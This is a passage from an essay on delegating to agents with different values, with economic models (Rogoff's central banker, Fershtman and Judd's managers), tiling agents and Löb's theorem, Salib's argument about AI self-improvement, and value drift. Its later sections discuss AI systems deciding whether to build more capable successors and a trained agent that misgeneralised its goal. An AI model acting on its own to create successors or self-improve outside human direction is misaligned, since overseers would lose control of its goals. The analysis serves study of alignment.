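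A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can accept more disagreement with the agent. Herrmann and colleagues imagine an underconfident forecaster who gives rain a probability of 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. The principal thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 − x if it rains and costs x if it does not.

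If x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, the forecaster will choose as she would have. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, he will take the bet only on wet days, which is better than she could do alone. So she never does worse by letting him decide, although he will refuse some bets that she would take if she knew his forecast. For instance, at a price of 0.9, he will turn down a guaranteed gain of 0.1.

This example involves a difference in beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to differences in values. Many people would rather not pay a financial adviser's fees, but they hire him because he invests better than they do. The reformer might likewise let a vain colleague present her order to the cabinet if his vanity makes him prepare well.

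An agent's greater reach complicates this, because someone who can do more will also face choices that the principal would never have faced. A political fixer who dines with the prime minister may be offered a seat in the cabinet if he drops the reformer's work on the prison. Nobody would make her that offer. She might therefore trust him with every decision she now faces and still be wise not to hand the work over to him.

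### A banker who dislikes inflation too much

In the cases so far, the agent's different values are mostly a drawback that the principal accepts to get ability or credibility. Sometimes, though, she needs the agent's values to differ from hers. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argues that a society can do better with a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than the society does.

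Employers and workers settle wages before they know what the central bank will do. Unexpected inflation then makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people. A central banker who shares the public's wish for more jobs will be tempted to create that inflation. But wage setters can foresee the temptation and ask for higher wages in advance. On average, the country then gets more inflation and no more jobs.

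A simplified model with invented numbers shows the trade-off:

- employment = π − e + s
- society's loss = (employment − 2)² + π²

Here π is inflation and e is the inflation people expected when they set wages. Employment is measured in percentage points above its normal level. The shock s is +2 or −2 with equal probability, and only the banker sees it before acting. Society would like employment 2 points above normal and no inflation.

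Suppose the banker multiplies the π² term in society's loss by a weight w. His best choice is π = (e + 2 − s)/(1 + w). If people know w and their forecasts are right on average, they will expect inflation of 2/w.

| The banker | Average inflation | Employment after a good or a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's values (w = 1) | 2 | +1 or −1 | 10 |
| Gives inflation four times the weight (w = 4) | 0.5 | +1.6 or −1.6 | 6.97 |
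| Cares about nothing except inflation | 0 | +2 or −2 | 8 |

Society does worst, by its own standard, with the banker who shares its values. It does better with the fanatic in the last row, but he does nothing to soften a bad shock. Rogoff likewise concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, because a fanatic lets employment vary too much when shocks are large.

It may be easier to give the central bank an inflation target below the rate society wants, as *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes, than to find a banker with unusual values. In the invented case, the government would take a banker who shares society's weights and tell him to aim for inflation of −2. Average inflation would then be 0, employment would vary by only 1 point either way, and the average loss would fall to 6. The paper finds that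 such a target beats Rogoff's banker as long as today's employment does not depend on yesterday's.

Herrendorf and Lockwood defend Rogoff's proposal in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*. If wage setters learn something about the shock before they sign contracts, the temptation to inflate varies from year to year, and no single target can cancel it. A government that cannot write instructions for every case may then still want a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does.

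The reformer is in a position like society's. Her colleagues resist her because they expect her to give way, and she always does, because another delay seems less bad than another scene. A deputy who minded delay more than she does would face less resistance. But she should first see whether an instruction would be enough, such as a public deadline that she would be embarrassed to miss. She also wouldn't want a deputy who cared only about the date, since he would close the prison on time even if the prisoners had nowhere to go.

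### Managers who sell too much

Firms can use the same device against each other. John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner who wants only profit may make more profit if his manager also cares about output. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reached a similar result for managers whose pay depends partly on sales revenue.

Take two firms that make the same product at the same cost. Each manager decides how much to produce, without knowing the other's decision, and the price then depends on their total output. Suppose that the price less the cost of a unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs. The first firm's profit is

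(12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

If the first manager maximises this, his best output is (12 − q₂)/2, so the more he expects his rival to produce, the less he produces. The rival reasons in the same way. When each produces 4, neither can do better by changing his output alone. Each firm then earns 4 per unit, for a profit of 16.

Suppose the first owner promises his manager a bonus of 3 for every unit sold. Each unit is then worth 3 more to the manager, so his best output rises to (15 − q₂)/2. The rival knows about the bonus and expects him to produce more, so she produces less. The first firm produces 6 and the second produces 3. Each unit now earns only 3, but the first firm makes 18 before paying the bonus, and its rival makes 9. The bonus need not leave the owner worse off, because he can lower the manager's fixed salary until his total pay is no more than he could earn elsewhere.

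If both owners can do this, neither gains in the end.

| | Outputs | Earned on each unit | Profits before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximise profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Only the first manager has a bonus, of 3 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Each owner chooses the best bonus in reply to the other's | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

In the last row, each owner pays a bonus of 2.4. Both would be better off if they dropped their bonuses together, but an owner who dropped his alone would earn only 10.24. Fershtman and Judd's formula for two equal firms gives the same profit of 11.52. Their manager maximises a mixture of profit and sales. If the product cost 12 a unit, the equivalent mixture would be four parts profit to one part sales.

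The result depends on what the rival knows. Suppose the first owner pays the bonus of 3 in secret. The rival still expects the first firm to produce 4, so she produces 4 too. The first manager, who knows this, produces 5.5. Each unit then earns 2.5, and the firm makes 13.75, which is less than the 16 it would have made with no bonus. The same happens if the rival has seen the contract but thinks the owner has quietly cancelled it. Like Kavka's retaliation-agents, the eager manager helps his employer only through what others expect of him. Fershtman and Judd assume that the managers know each other's contracts. They find this reasonable because contracts rarely change, so managers would learn each other's incentives over time. They also note that each owner wants his manager's incentives to be public.

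The best choice of manager also depends on how rivals respond to aggression. In the example, the rival retreats. Fershtman and Judd find that if the firms instead sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, a manager who expects his rival to charge more will charge more himself. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is less keen on sales than a profit-maximiser would be, and both firms earn more at their customers' expense. The advantage of distorting a manager's incentives disappears when a very large number of firms compete on output, and a monopolist has no rival to influence.

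Fershtman and Judd mention that owners can get the behaviour they want by hiring people already known for it instead of writing special contracts. The reformer's wish for a ruthless deputy is similar, and it makes sense if her colleagues back down when they meet someone tougher. If they respond aggressively to aggression, she would do better with somebody even milder than herself. And if they can appoint ruthless deputies too, the ministry may end up like the two firms, with everyone fighting harder and the prison still open.

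### Successors one cannot predict

An owner can dismiss a manager who sells too much. A successor agent, which a person creates or appoints to act after her or in her place, is harder to correct, especially if it is cleverer than she is. She can't check all its decisions in advance, because if she could work out everything it would do, she would hardly need it.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed this difficulty in a 2015 paper on what they called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. I can be confident that a chess champion will beat me, even though I can't predict any of her moves, because I know that she wants to win and chooses moves well. Fallenstein and Soares argued that an AI system would have to reason about a more capable successor in this abstract way.

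Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had tried in 2013 to describe agents that could do it. They called them tiling agents, because each agent approves a successor built on much the same pattern, as one tile follows another across a floor. Their simplest agent acts only when it can prove that the action will serve its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof, and the trouble arises as follows:

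1. The first agent does not know which actions the successor will take. It knows only that the successor will have proved each of them to be good.
2. To approve the successor, the first agent therefore has to prove that whatever the system proves to be good really is good.
3. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.
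4. So the first agent can approve only the actions that it could have proved good by itself, and it cannot give the successor the general trust that delegation needs.

The agent could safely approve a successor with a weaker system of proof. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, so each generation would lose some reasoning power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but said they only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They also left open how agents that reason with probabilities should decide whether to approve a successor. Fallenstein and Soares thought real systems were unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs.

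People manage without such proof. A retiring doctor hands her patients to a younger colleague after watching him work for a year. Her evidence could mislead her, but she doesn't demand certainty that all his future judgements will be right. Herrmann and colleagues describe total trust, a counterpart of step 2 for agents who reason with probabilities, and also conclude that a principal rarely has it. The doctor only needs to trust her colleague enough to treat the patients she is handing over.

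### Would an AI build its own replacement?

A successor that reasons perfectly may still pursue the wrong goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) uses this danger to challenge the common prediction that an AI system able to make itself more capable would do so. He argues that if powerful AI threatens people because its goals may differ from theirs, a more powerful AI threatens the system that builds it for the same reason. Salib says readers can take words such as "want" as metaphors for how such a system would behave.

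His example is a system that makes paper clips and could build a better system. If it gives the new system a copy of its own goal, and that goal counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two will compete for metal and the new system will win.

The first system might try to prevent this by giving both systems one shared score. Salib replies that a system trained on a score may not have learned to care about it. Training that rewards making clips also rewards bending metal, so the first system may have come to value bending. The second may discover that casting is quicker and come to value that instead. The second system would then score higher, but by the first system's values it would be wasting metal.

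Salib mentions an experiment in which something like this happened. Researchers trained a system to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

He thinks AI systems will probably be able to recognise the danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to make a successor's goals match their own. Most people can follow the argument about danger, but only a few can do advanced AI research, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to secure an AI's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause once AI systems are about as capable as people, at least if the systems get to decide.

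*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because becoming smarter helps almost anyone achieve what they want. This holds only if the smarter agent still wants the same thing, which Salib doubts.

But Salib's argument needs more than doubt about whether a successor would keep the first system's goal. Suppose a successor would make three times as many bent clips if it kept the goal, and none if it lost it. The first system should then build the successor if the chance that it keeps the goal is better than one in three, unless a successor with other goals would do active harm. Salib also concedes that a system could run the same program on faster hardware at relatively low risk, though he thinks a large change in speed alone might alter its goals.

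The choice may not belong to the AI system anyway. Salib judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now do much of the programming and some of the research for the models that follow them, but people still direct the work.

Salib's argument also bears on whether the reformer should change herself or appoint someone else. In a note, he says that the argument is about preserving goals, not metaphysical identity. On the AI Alignment Forum, he adds that an AI faces the same risk whether it builds a successor or modifies itself: the new system may not share the old one's goals, and would then have no reason to change back. A ruthless deputy might lose interest in the prison just as the reformer's later self might, though she could monitor the deputy.

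### Twenty handovers

A small risk at each handover becomes a large one over many handovers. Suppose an end has a 0.95 probability of surviving each handover from one agent to the next, and the handovers are independent. Its probability of surviving n handovers is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. For the end to have about a 0.90 probability of surviving twenty, each handover would have to succeed with a probability of 0.995. Gradual change in the values of a person, an institution or a line of agents is called value drift. A line of agents can drift far even if each agent picks its successor carefully.

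The handovers may well not be independent. Suppose that half of all institutions have a founding charter so clear that their ends always survive, while in the other half an end survives each handover with a probability of 0.9. An institution picked at random then has a 0.95 chance of keeping its end through the first handover, as before, but its chance of keeping it through twenty is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.56. An institution that has kept its end through ten handovers is also more likely to have a clear charter, which is some reason to trust it with the eleventh.

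How each agent checks its successor also matters. If every director of a charity hires someone who differs from him only slightly, each appointment will look safe, but the twentieth director may have almost nothing in common with the founder. The gentle warder changed like this, one disposition at a time. A director who also compares each candidate with the founder's letters has a better chance of noticing the drift, though he may decide that the founder was wrong.

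The reformer might need only a single vote to close the prison. If one ruthless deputy can win it, he will have little time to do damage by acting on his other values. But keeping the prison closed could take decades and many ministers, any of whom might want to reopen it, so she needs people who care what happens to prisoners, or a buyer who will demolish the building.
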